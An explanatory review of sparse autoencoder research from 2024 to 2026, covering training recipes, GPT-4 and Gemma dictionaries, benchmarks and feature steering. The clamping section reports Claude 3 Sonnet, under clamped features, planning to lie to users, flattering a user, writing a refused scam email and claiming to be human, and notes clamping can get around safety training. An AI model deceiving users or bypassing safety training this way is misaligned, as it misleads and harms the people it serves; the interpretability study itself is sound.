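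Even with a complete dictionary, researchers would still have to trace how features interact to explain how the model works. The team expected attention layers to have their own superposition problem, with features spread over several attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). They were also increasingly concerned that overlapping directions would produce many spurious connections between features, which could obscure the real ones. The one-layer team's worry about who would examine all the features remained, and now applied to the connections too.

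The theory behind this work was still largely untested. Templeton and colleagues were fairly convinced that features and superposition were useful ideas in practice, but, like the one-layer team, they thought that some features might be surfaces with several dimensions. In the April notes, their co-author Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once believed to be heat. Sadi Carnot used caloric theory to work out his cycle for heat engines, which remained valid after the theory was abandoned. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might well turn out to be wrong too, but could still be correct enough to be useful.

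## New training recipes in 2024 and the GPT-4 dictionary

Shrinkage and dead features hurt Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries, and both problems come largely from the 2023 recipe for training autoencoders. Between April and July 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three recipes meant to replace it, relying mainly on one kind of graph as evidence.

### The curve everyone tried to move

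The graph plots L0 against reconstruction error or loss recovered for dictionaries of the same size trained with different penalty weights. Lowering L0, the average number of features used on each token, makes the reconstruction worse. A recipe counts as better if its reconstruction is more accurate at every L0, which researchers call a Pareto improvement.

The L1 penalty left obvious room for improvement because it penalizes how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. The curve of reconstruction quality against sparsity was also convenient because it needs no human raters. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observed in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, that papers on new recipes usually relied on this trade-off, and that their interpretability results were often inconclusive or secondary.

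The new recipes differ mainly in their rule for when a feature fires. Feature i has a raw score zᵢ, which is its weighted sum of the activation plus its constant. In the 2023 recipe, the feature fires whenever zᵢ is above zero.

Suppose a feature's raw score is 2 when the true feature is present and 0.3 when only interfering features are. The ReLU passes both scores, so the feature also fires when the true feature is absent. Training can stop the false firing by lowering the constant by 0.3, but this also reduces the correct score to 1.7. A separate threshold of, say, 0.5 would stop the false firing and keep the full 2. All three recipes provide something like this threshold.

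### Gated SAEs

In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave each feature two scores. A gate score gᵢ decides whether the feature fires, and the raw score sets its strength:

fᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores, so it doesn't push the strengths down. But a gate is either open or shut, and a small change to its weights usually leaves it as it was, so the reconstruction error gives training no guidance on how to adjust it. The team therefore added a third term to the loss:

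loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(ReLU(g₁) + ReLU(g₂) + …) + ‖x − x″‖²

Here x″ is the reconstruction the decoder would produce if it used the gate scores as strengths. This term rewards gates that open for features the activation contains. Training doesn't use the term to adjust the decoder, so the shrunken gate scores can't distort the feature directions.

The two scores share their encoder weights, apart from a scale and a constant, so the autoencoder needs only two extra numbers per feature. This sharing makes the gate a threshold on the raw score.

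The team compared the two recipes on a one-layer model, on Pythia-2.8B, and on Google's open model Gemma-7B. A Gated training step takes up to 50% more compute, so they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50% more features. At many places in the models, Gated SAEs needed only half as many active features as ordinary ones for the same loss recovered. Gated SAEs also removed shrinkage, in the sense that rescaling their reconstructions would no longer reduce the error.

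Most of the gain from Gated SAEs came from better encoder and decoder directions rather than from removing shrinkage. When the team froze an ordinary dictionary's directions and learned only new scales and constants for the strengths, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap to Gated SAEs remained.

It is less clear that the features became easier to understand. Raters who didn't know which recipe a feature came from judged each of 342 features to be interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that gated features were at least comparable in interpretability.

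### TopK

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, dropped the sparsity penalty altogether in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They revived a method that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed in 2013, which keeps a fixed number of features on each token:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the token's k largest raw scores, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x′‖²

TopK has no L1 penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. Researchers set L0 directly by choosing k instead of searching for a penalty weight that produces it. On GPT-2 small with 32,768 features, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU recipe at the same L0 and about as well as Gated SAEs. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary size.

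However, TopK dictionaries adapt too closely to their k. Reconstruction gets substantially worse when a dictionary uses many more features than it did in training. Adding a second loss, computed with four times as many features and given an eighth of the weight, largely fixed this but made the dictionary slightly worse at the original k. TopK also uses exactly k features on every token, no matter how much the token contains, and the OpenAI team thought this was probably not the best choice.

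### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

In July, the DeepMind group returned with a simpler design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each feature its own learned threshold θᵢ and penalised L0 itself:

fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The number of active features changes in jumps, which is why earlier recipes had used the L1 penalty instead. The group's solution was to consider the average loss over many activations, which changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Raising θᵢ slightly switches the feature off on the few tokens where its raw score was only just above the threshold. Each of these tokens saves λ but adds some reconstruction error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

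(average error added per token − λ) × (share of tokens with a raw score near θᵢ)

Training estimates both parts from the tokens whose raw scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold. It raises the threshold when dropping the feature on those tokens would increase the reconstruction error by less than λ, and lowers it when the increase would be larger.

The group trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and three kinds of site, with 8 billion tokens each. JumpReLU gave consistently more faithful reconstructions than Gated SAEs and matched or slightly beat TopK. It had few dead features without any special measures, and unlike TopK it doesn't have to sort raw scores. The group called JumpReLU "a mild improvement". Both JumpReLU and TopK produced more features than Gated SAEs that fire on over a tenth of all tokens. Such features tend to be hard to interpret,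 but they made up under 0.06% of the dictionary. Five raters judged 405 features from the three recipes, again without knowing which recipe each came from, and found them similarly interpretable.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) removed TopK's fixed number of features per token. The method keeps the n × k largest raw scores across a batch of n tokens, so k is only an average, and some tokens used a single feature while others used more than 80. After training, a single threshold replaces the comparison within a batch, so that a feature's strength on one token doesn't depend on which other tokens are processed with it. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It beat JumpReLU on every measure for GPT-2 small, but on Gemma, although its reconstruction error was lower, it disturbed the model's predictions less only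 at the lowest L0, 16. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability and assumed it would be similar to TopK's because the designs are so alike. The method is still in use, for example in every autoencoder in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Changing what the autoencoder copies

Two other proposals from 2024 changed the training target instead of the firing rule. To keep the autoencoder from learning patterns in the text that the language model doesn't use, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained it on the model's predictions, which they compared by KL divergence:

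loss = KL(original predictions, predictions with the reconstruction inserted) + sparsity penalty

Braun and colleagues reported that these dictionaries explained more of the model's performance with fewer features in total and fewer active on each input, and were no less interpretable. Some of the gain in explained performance is expected, because the loss rewards something close to it. The objective also doesn't require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation, so later layers could reach the same prediction through different computations.

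Transcoders are for tracing how features in one layer affect those in another. An SAE feature in an MLP layer usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so its connections to earlier features change with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a wide, sparse layer that receives the MLP layer's input x and has to reproduce its output:

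loss = ‖MLP(x) − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The sparse layer then replaces the original. The connection between two features splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input, which researchers can read from the weights. On models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Researchers have since used them outside language, as in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025).

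### Sixteen million features on GPT-4

OpenAI announced its largest dictionary on 6 June 2024, sixteen days after Anthropic's Sonnet paper. Gao and colleagues had trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, using 40 billion tokens in 64-token passages. They chose a point five-sixths of the way through the model, where they expected many features that weren't yet specialised for predicting the next token. They published the work at ICLR in 2025.

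Their bigger advance over Anthropic was in keeping features alive. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their experiments on GPT-2 small. Two changes together prevented most of this. Each feature started with encoder weights parallel to its direction, and an auxiliary loss gave dead features something to learn:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + (1/32)‖e − e′‖²

where e = x − x′ is what the live features failed to reconstruct, and e′ is an attempt to rebuild it from dead features alone, usually the 512 with the highest raw scores. Dead features therefore move towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is missing. This takes about 10% more compute.

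In the 16-million-feature dictionary, 7% of features were dead by the test Anthropic had used. That left about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which was twice the size.

### How the error scales

Anthropic's scaling laws gave the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute. Gao and colleagues fitted similar laws but thought them "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. An autoencoder is valued for its features, unlike a language model, which is valued for its predictions, and a larger dictionary reaches a low error more easily whether or not its features are better. They therefore also trained dictionaries of different sizes until the error stopped falling.

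For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train the dictionary to convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about three times the compute, compared with four times if tokens had to grow in proportion to features. The team noted that this trend must break at some point, because each feature would otherwise end up with almost no examples to learn from.

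They also fitted a single formula for how the error depends on n and k. With their GPT-4 coefficients and k = 32, it comes to about

error ≈ 1.5 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

where an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The predicted error is about 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. Halving the first term takes around 70 times as many features, and the second term doesn't shrink at all unless k increases.

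The constant term surprised the team, since a large enough dictionary can in principle reconstruct anything. They suspected that some of the activation has little structure to learn. The error fell only as n^(−0.04) on 768-dimensional random noise, but as about n^(−0.26) on GPT-2 small's activations, which are also 768-dimensional. At a fixed k, larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

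### OpenAI's tests of quality

Gao and colleagues proposed four other tests because they didn't regard a better curve as the goal. One test measures GPT-4's prediction loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces its real activations. With the 16-million-feature dictionary, the loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same substitution gets 98.2% on the usual loss recovered score, but that score is lenient on the residual stream, so the compute comparison is much more informative. Prediction loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute.

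The researchers also tested whether the dictionary had features for concepts they expected to find. For each of 61 labelled datasets, on subjects such as sentiment and language, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the label. TopK did better than ReLU, and both did much better than single coordinates of the residual stream. They admitted that the test was noisy and relied on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

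To test explanations, they used a program that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. They measured the patterns' recall (the share of the feature's activations they caught) and precision (the share of their matches that were right). TopK features had over 1.5 times the recall of ReLU features at slightly lower precision. Because the program needs little compute, the team could also replace every feature's activations in a GPT-2 small dictionary with those predicted from its patterns and measure the loss. Bricken and colleagues had found that this test took far too much compute with a language model. The patterns explained more of the model's behaviour than pairs of adjacent tokens would, but the method can capture only very simple features.

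The last test removed one feature at a time and measured how widely the effects spread over the logits for the current and later tokens. Removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the logits, compared with about 60% for removing a coordinate of the residual stream.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four tests. Raising k, the number of active features, made features harder to describe with token patterns, but improved the labelled-concept scores and made the effects of removing a feature more concentrated. At k = 512, close to GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, these gains reversed, and many features fired so often that they were harder to interpret.

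OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), reported that many features fired with no clear pattern and that the team had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. OpenAI thought that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

### What the contest measured

A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, but nobody would learn anything from it. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both pointed out this flaw in the curve. A better curve is therefore evidence of a better dictionary only if results on other tests also improve.

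Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 dictionaries with seven recipes and scored them on eight tests. The largest had 65,000 features, and most of the analysis concerns Gemma 2 2B. The ReLU recipe did worse than the others on five of the eight tests. Among the newer recipes, how well a recipe balanced reconstruction against sparsity was a poor guide to how it did on the tests. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, but most of these differences had faded by an L0 of a few hundred.

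The clearest exception to the curve was the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in December 2024. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together, so the smallest has to reconstruct activations without help from the rest. It reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK but came first on five of the eight tests at typical values of L0. One of these tests measures feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases where a more specific feature fires instead. Another checks whether editing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing another, such as the language people speak there.

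Larger dictionaries scored better on loss recovered and automated descriptions, the measures papers most often reported. For most recipes, however, they also showed more absorption, and removing a fixed number of features was less effective at erasing a single concept. Their features were worse at isolating concepts, which reconstruction and description scores did not show. Only Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this problem.

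Chanin (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using two that failed badly. Both remove features and check whether the right concept disappears, and at some settings their scores fell as an autoencoder trained for longer. Matryoshka SAEs had led on both, so that part of their advantage is now doubtful. Their lead on absorption doesn't depend on these two measures, but Chanin didn't audit the absorption test.

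He also found that the tests were better at distinguishing very different dictionaries than similar ones. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka recipe three times each, changing only the random seed. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between the variants that he could confidently separate from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

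## Golden Gate Claude and steering by fixing a feature's value

Templeton and colleagues also clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet, fixing them at chosen values to see whether the output would change to match what the features represented. The week their paper came out, Anthropic let the public talk to an altered version of the model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

### How clamping works

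To clamp a feature, the team used the dictionaries from the middle of Sonnet and did the following at every token, in the user's question as well as in the answer:

1. Run Sonnet up to the middle layer and record the activation x.
2. Pass x through the autoencoder to get the feature strengths and the reconstruction x′.
3. Subtract to get the reconstruction error, e = x − x′.
4. Replace the strength of the chosen feature j with a fixed value c, leave the other strengths alone, and decode again.
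5. Add e back and run the remaining layers on the result.

Most of this arithmetic cancels. The other features contribute the same amount before and after, so the net change is

new activation = x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

where fⱼ is the feature's normal strength and dⱼ is its direction. On a token where the feature is silent, clamping just adds c times the direction.

The team kept the reconstruction error because the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations unexplained. Dropping it would have degraded the activations, and nobody could have told whether a change in the output came from the feature or from the missing part. With the error added back, setting c to the feature's normal strength changes nothing, so any difference in the output comes from the clamp.

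The team measured c in multiples of the highest strength the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data, and typically tried values from −10 to 10. The encoder never produces a negative strength, but a negative c subtracts the feature's direction. At around 100 times the maximum, Sonnet usually broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. Interesting effects typically required values outside the feature's normal range. The team suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one.

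### What clamping did to Sonnet

| Feature | Value (multiple of maximum) | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Transport infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Code errors | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code errors | −5 | Ignored a bug and gave the output the code should have had |
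| Addition | 5 | Said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 |
| Unsafe code | 5 | Wrote a program with a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for "inventing" an old saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000 |
| AI assistant | −2 | Said it was a person |

Sonnet normally refused the scam email request as unethical, so clamping can get around a model's safety training. In another experiment, the team asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it said it had, though a transformer can't do this. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When the team clamped that feature at twice its maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

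The team labeled the features based on the texts that activate them, but clamped them where they were inactive. The effects still matched the labels, which is good evidence that the labels are roughly right. The addition example is especially convincing because Sonnet made exactly the mistake the label predicts, and even explained that the function returns a sum.

These are selected successes, and the team gave no success rate for features in general. They compared clamping with a simpler method on seven cases where clamping had worked. For each case, they averaged Sonnet's activations on one or two texts about the concept, then subtracted the average on one or two texts that weren't about it. Adding multiples of this difference to Sonnet's activations worked about as well as clamping in two cases and failed in the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The choice of cases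 favoured clamping, and the team tuned the simpler method by hand. They noted that the simpler method might match or beat features if given more examples.

### A day on claude.ai

Anthropic put the bridge version, "Golden Gate Claude", online for 24 hours as a research demonstration. Anyone could talk to it on claude.ai by clicking a bridge logo at the side of the page. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and a request for a love story produced one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

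To make Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic changed the model's activations but left its weights and the text of the conversation the same. Anthropic stressed in its announcement that it hadn't used a system prompt, which would add text to every input telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge, or fine-tuning, which would change the weights by training on extra data. It called this "a precise, surgical change" and said that finding and altering features in Claude made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how large language models work.

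The developer and blogger Simon Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird" in *Golden Gate Claude*. When he asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", and its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels involved pouring the chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination". A reader of the forum post *i am the golden gate bridge* rewrote the opening of Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" so that the universe consisted of bridge spans. The UCSF NeuroAI Lab, in *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), counted the clamping among the most striking examples in Anthropic's work.

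The demonstration showed that one direction from a dictionary can change what a commercial model writes, in a way that matches the direction's label. It is only weak evidence that the change was precise, because Sonnet's recipe became useless, and a precise change would have left its ability to write recipes intact. It also doesn't show how many of Sonnet's concepts the dictionary is missing, since one feature can work even if millions are absent. Making a model talk about a bridge doesn't show that steering can reliably stop a model from deceiving people.

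### Anthropic's test on social bias

In October 2024, Anthropic published a more careful test, *Evaluating feature steering*, in which Esin Durmus and colleagues steered Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and with questions about medical research.

Steering values between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on Sonnet's scores, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. The team was surprised that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. The bridge and scam-email examples in the May paper used a value of 10, well outside that range.

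Even within this range, steering had effects not suggested by the features' labels. One feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased Sonnet's gender-bias score on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. In multiple-choice questions about politics, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. It also changed anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

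Anthropic explained that it had chosen the features by the contexts in which they fire, which doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. Steering with a feature for discussions of gender bias might make the model dwell on gender, which the test could count as more bias. This limits what can be concluded from the May paper, where the effects in the examples shown had matched the features' labels.

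Two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ. At a steering strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut the age-bias score by 17% and the overall score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on the test. The team also ran a small experiment with written instructions instead of features, and the two methods had comparable effects, both intended and unintended. If instructions work as well, they are much easier to use because they don't require an autoencoder.

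Anthropic acknowledged that its study covered only 29 of millions of features, used only multiple-choice tests, and estimated each probability from ten samples. It also noted that steering altered how Sonnet processed the user's question, which may have caused some of the unintended effects. A separate study of a smaller model, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), reported similar practical drawbacks to steering.

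### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford, made the comparison missing from Anthropic's studies. They tested about a dozen methods on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers per model, they took 500 concepts from the machine-written descriptions of features in publicly available autoencoders. This choice should have favoured the autoencoders, since each concept came from a feature that was supposed to represent it.

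For each concept, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while a method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it responded to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe would probably have scored well on the concept and badly on the instruction. The team tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

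They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text. The detection score below is the probability that a method ranks a text containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to steer and detect | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
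| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction about the concept, which they put before the user's request. Prompting beat the SAE feature on about 94% of concepts. Fine-tuning came second, with average scores from 0.615 to 0.741 depending on the variant. ReFT-r1, their own method, also needs labelled examples.

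Difference in means is essentially the simpler method Anthropic had tried in May 2024 with a handful of texts. With 144 examples per concept, it beat SAE features, as Anthropic had said it might. A language model generated the examples for less than a cent per concept. Much simpler methods did better than SAE features, but SAE features still beat linear probes and several other methods at steering.

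The feature labels may partly explain the poor scores. They often describe single words and miss more abstract meanings, and Wu and colleagues accepted that this contributed. But choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering at all, so the feature that best detects a concept is evidently not always the best one for steering the model toward it.

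### Choosing features by what they do

The replies to AxBench started from this difference between recognising a concept and producing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguished input features, which mainly reflect the text a model reads, from output features, which mainly influence what it writes. For example, one feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B or 9B fires on the word "primary". Turning it up to high strength made the model repeat "school", as if it had just read "primary", rather than write about anything primary.

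To find output features, Arad and colleagues multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output weights and noted the 20 tokens it promoted most. They then ran the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up, and checked whether any of those tokens became likely. The test takes one run per feature and needs no labelled data. Features in early layers mostly scored near zero, while those in the last third of layers scored much higher. Features in the middle layers did poorly as both input and output features, perhaps because later layers process them further.

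On AxBench with Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with a high output score raised the average steering score to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues described this as a two- to threefold improvement over the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. But Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered runs had already reached 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered averages also cover only features that passed, while the competing methods were scored on all the concepts. Even with these advantages, SAE steering scored about half as high as prompting, which scored 1.07 at each layer. It beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came close at layer 20.

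Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined methods that steer with 100 or more features at once. These methods rank features by how much their activations differ between examples with and without the desired behaviour, then keep the highest-ranked ones. The ranking proved to be a rough guide, as some mixtures of the top 50 features and 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th steered better than the top 100.

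One reason is feature splitting, which can put one narrow version of a concept near the top of the list and another far down. Liu and colleagues therefore added features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones. The gains were small. On a sentiment task with Llama-2-7B, the best method's success rate rose from 65.6% to 66.9%. A difference in means reached 45.0%, and the model without steering reached 38.2%. On a task with Gemma-2-2B where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned, SAE steering did no better than a difference in means, with both at about 60%.

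By August 2026, SAE steering could match or beat other ways of editing activations, at least on some models and tasks. How it compared with prompting had changed much less. Liu and colleagues left prompting out of their main comparison, and the improved results on AxBench were still well below those of prompting. Methods that steer with many features at once also lose some of Golden Gate Claude's appeal, because they need labelled examples and adjust a hundred or more features instead of a single one that people can name.

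## Openly released dictionaries and shared tools

Wu et al. and Arad et al. both used autoencoders from Gemma Scope for steering, so they didn't have to train their own. Gemma Scope is a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind released in 2024. Sharing dictionaries is worthwhile because training one takes much more data and compute than using it.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained most of the dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* on 8 billion activations each. A residual-stream activation in Gemma 2 9B is a list of 3,584 numbers. At four bytes per number, 8 billion activations from one place in the model fill about 100 tebibytes (110 trillion bytes). The group stored the activations on disk so that it could train many dictionaries on the same data. It estimated that storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

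Once the data was ready, training a 131,000-feature dictionary on eight of Google's TPU chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations, so a full run lasts about a day. To use the finished dictionary, a researcher runs the language model and multiplies its activations by the dictionary's encoder and decoder weights, which total about 940 million numbers, roughly a tenth of the model's size.

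### Dictionaries for GPT-2 small

Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, released a set of dictionaries in February 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. He chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it closely. He trained one dictionary of about 25,000 features on the residual stream at each of the model's 12 layers. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer.

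Training at this scale cost little. Bloom had previously needed 20 hours to train a dictionary of 50,000 features, which he estimated cost about $10 in computing. The new dictionaries took about three hours each, so all twelve would cost less than $20 at the same rate. The release mostly saved other people trial and error.

Within a day of publication, a reader found a bug in Bloom's version of ghost grads, Anthropic's extra training signal for dead features. Bloom had credited ghost grads with the low number of dead features, but after further tests he attributed much of it to the smaller dictionaries. The average number of active features rose from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth. Some of that rise is probably because Bloom used the same penalty weight for every layer, although activations are larger in later layers and the penalty therefore has less influence there.

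Other groups also released dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024) covered the outputs of its attention layers, and OpenAI released a set in June 2024 with its paper on training a dictionary for GPT-4. OpenAI also published code and a viewer for browsing features, including some from GPT-4. It didn't release the GPT-4 dictionary, which outsiders could hardly have used without access to GPT-4's activations.

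### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on 31 July, hoping that other researchers would use it to study chain-of-thought reasoning, hallucinations and jailbreaks in larger models. Earlier work on modern models had usually covered the residual stream at one layer. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, which researchers need to trace a computation from one layer to the next.

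| Model | Layers, counted from 0 | Places in each layer | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All 42 | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10, 22, 34 | Residual stream | 131,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 9, 20, 31 | Residual stream | 16,000 and 131,000 |

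The first two rows alone total 408 dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues trained each at several levels of sparsity, so the full release contains more than 2,000. They also trained dictionaries with a million features at three layers of each of the two smaller models. To support research on feature splitting, they added a series of dictionaries at one layer of each of these models, with the number of features doubling at each step from 16,000 to 524,000.

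The main Gemma Scope release has over 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Producing it took more than 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Its weights have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them with attribution, while the Gemma 2 models have a separate licence.

All the dictionaries use JumpReLU, the group's own training recipe. Lieberum and colleagues measured quality by inserting each reconstruction into the running model and reporting the increase in loss, rather than loss recovered. Loss increased most for the residual-stream dictionaries, even though they reconstructed their activations about as accurately as the others did. The group reasoned that earlier layers can pass information to later ones only through the residual stream, whereas a single MLP or attention layer contributes a small part of the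 stream's contents.

The dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, perhaps because the group had trained them on mostly English text. Dictionaries trained on the original 9B model also worked on its chat version. Inserting them raised the loss only slightly more than inserting dictionaries trained on the chat model itself, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The group suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features, and adds some chat features that matter little for predicting the next token.

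The evidence on whether people can understand the features is more limited. It comes from the earlier JumpReLU study, which covered only three layers of the 9B model. Lieberum and colleagues listed whether autoencoders find a model's "true" concepts as an open problem.

### Dictionaries for Llama models

In October 2024, He, Shu and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, released *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 dictionaries for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, along with a transcoder for the MLP layer. Each came in two sizes, with 32,000 and 128,000 features. They trained the dictionaries on SlimPajama, a public text collection, whereas Google's training text is private.

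He et al. tested how well the dictionaries work outside their training conditions. They trained the dictionaries on 1,024-token passages, and reconstruction error was 12% higher in the last stretch of 8,192-token documents. Inserting one middle-layer dictionary raised the loss by 0.090 on the chat version of the model, compared with 0.162 on the original. They warned that the smaller increase didn't mean the dictionary suited the chat model better, since predictions on chat text may be less sensitive to errors. When they checked a sample of features by hand, about 10% had no discernible meaning.

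Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, also hosts features for Llama 3.1 8B from EleutherAI and for Llama 3.3 70B from the start-up Goodfire. Goodfire had earlier offered an online interface for steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which it described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. By February 2026 it had deprecated the interface and the API, but researchers can keep using any dictionary weights they have downloaded.

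### Gemma Scope 2 and other later releases

Later releases covered newer open models. Neuronpedia's list includes dictionaries for OpenAI's gpt-oss and for a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, David Chanin released dictionaries for Gemma 2 and the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, trained with the nested method that had done well in SAEBench.

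Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* came out on 19 December 2025 and was by far the largest release. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in original and chat versions. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. Both releases use the CC-BY-4.0 licence.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, described several changes to the recipe. The earlier penalty on L0 made researchers search for a weight λ that gave the sparsity they wanted. The new penalty lets them name a target T:

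penalty = λ × (2/T) × (L0 − T)²

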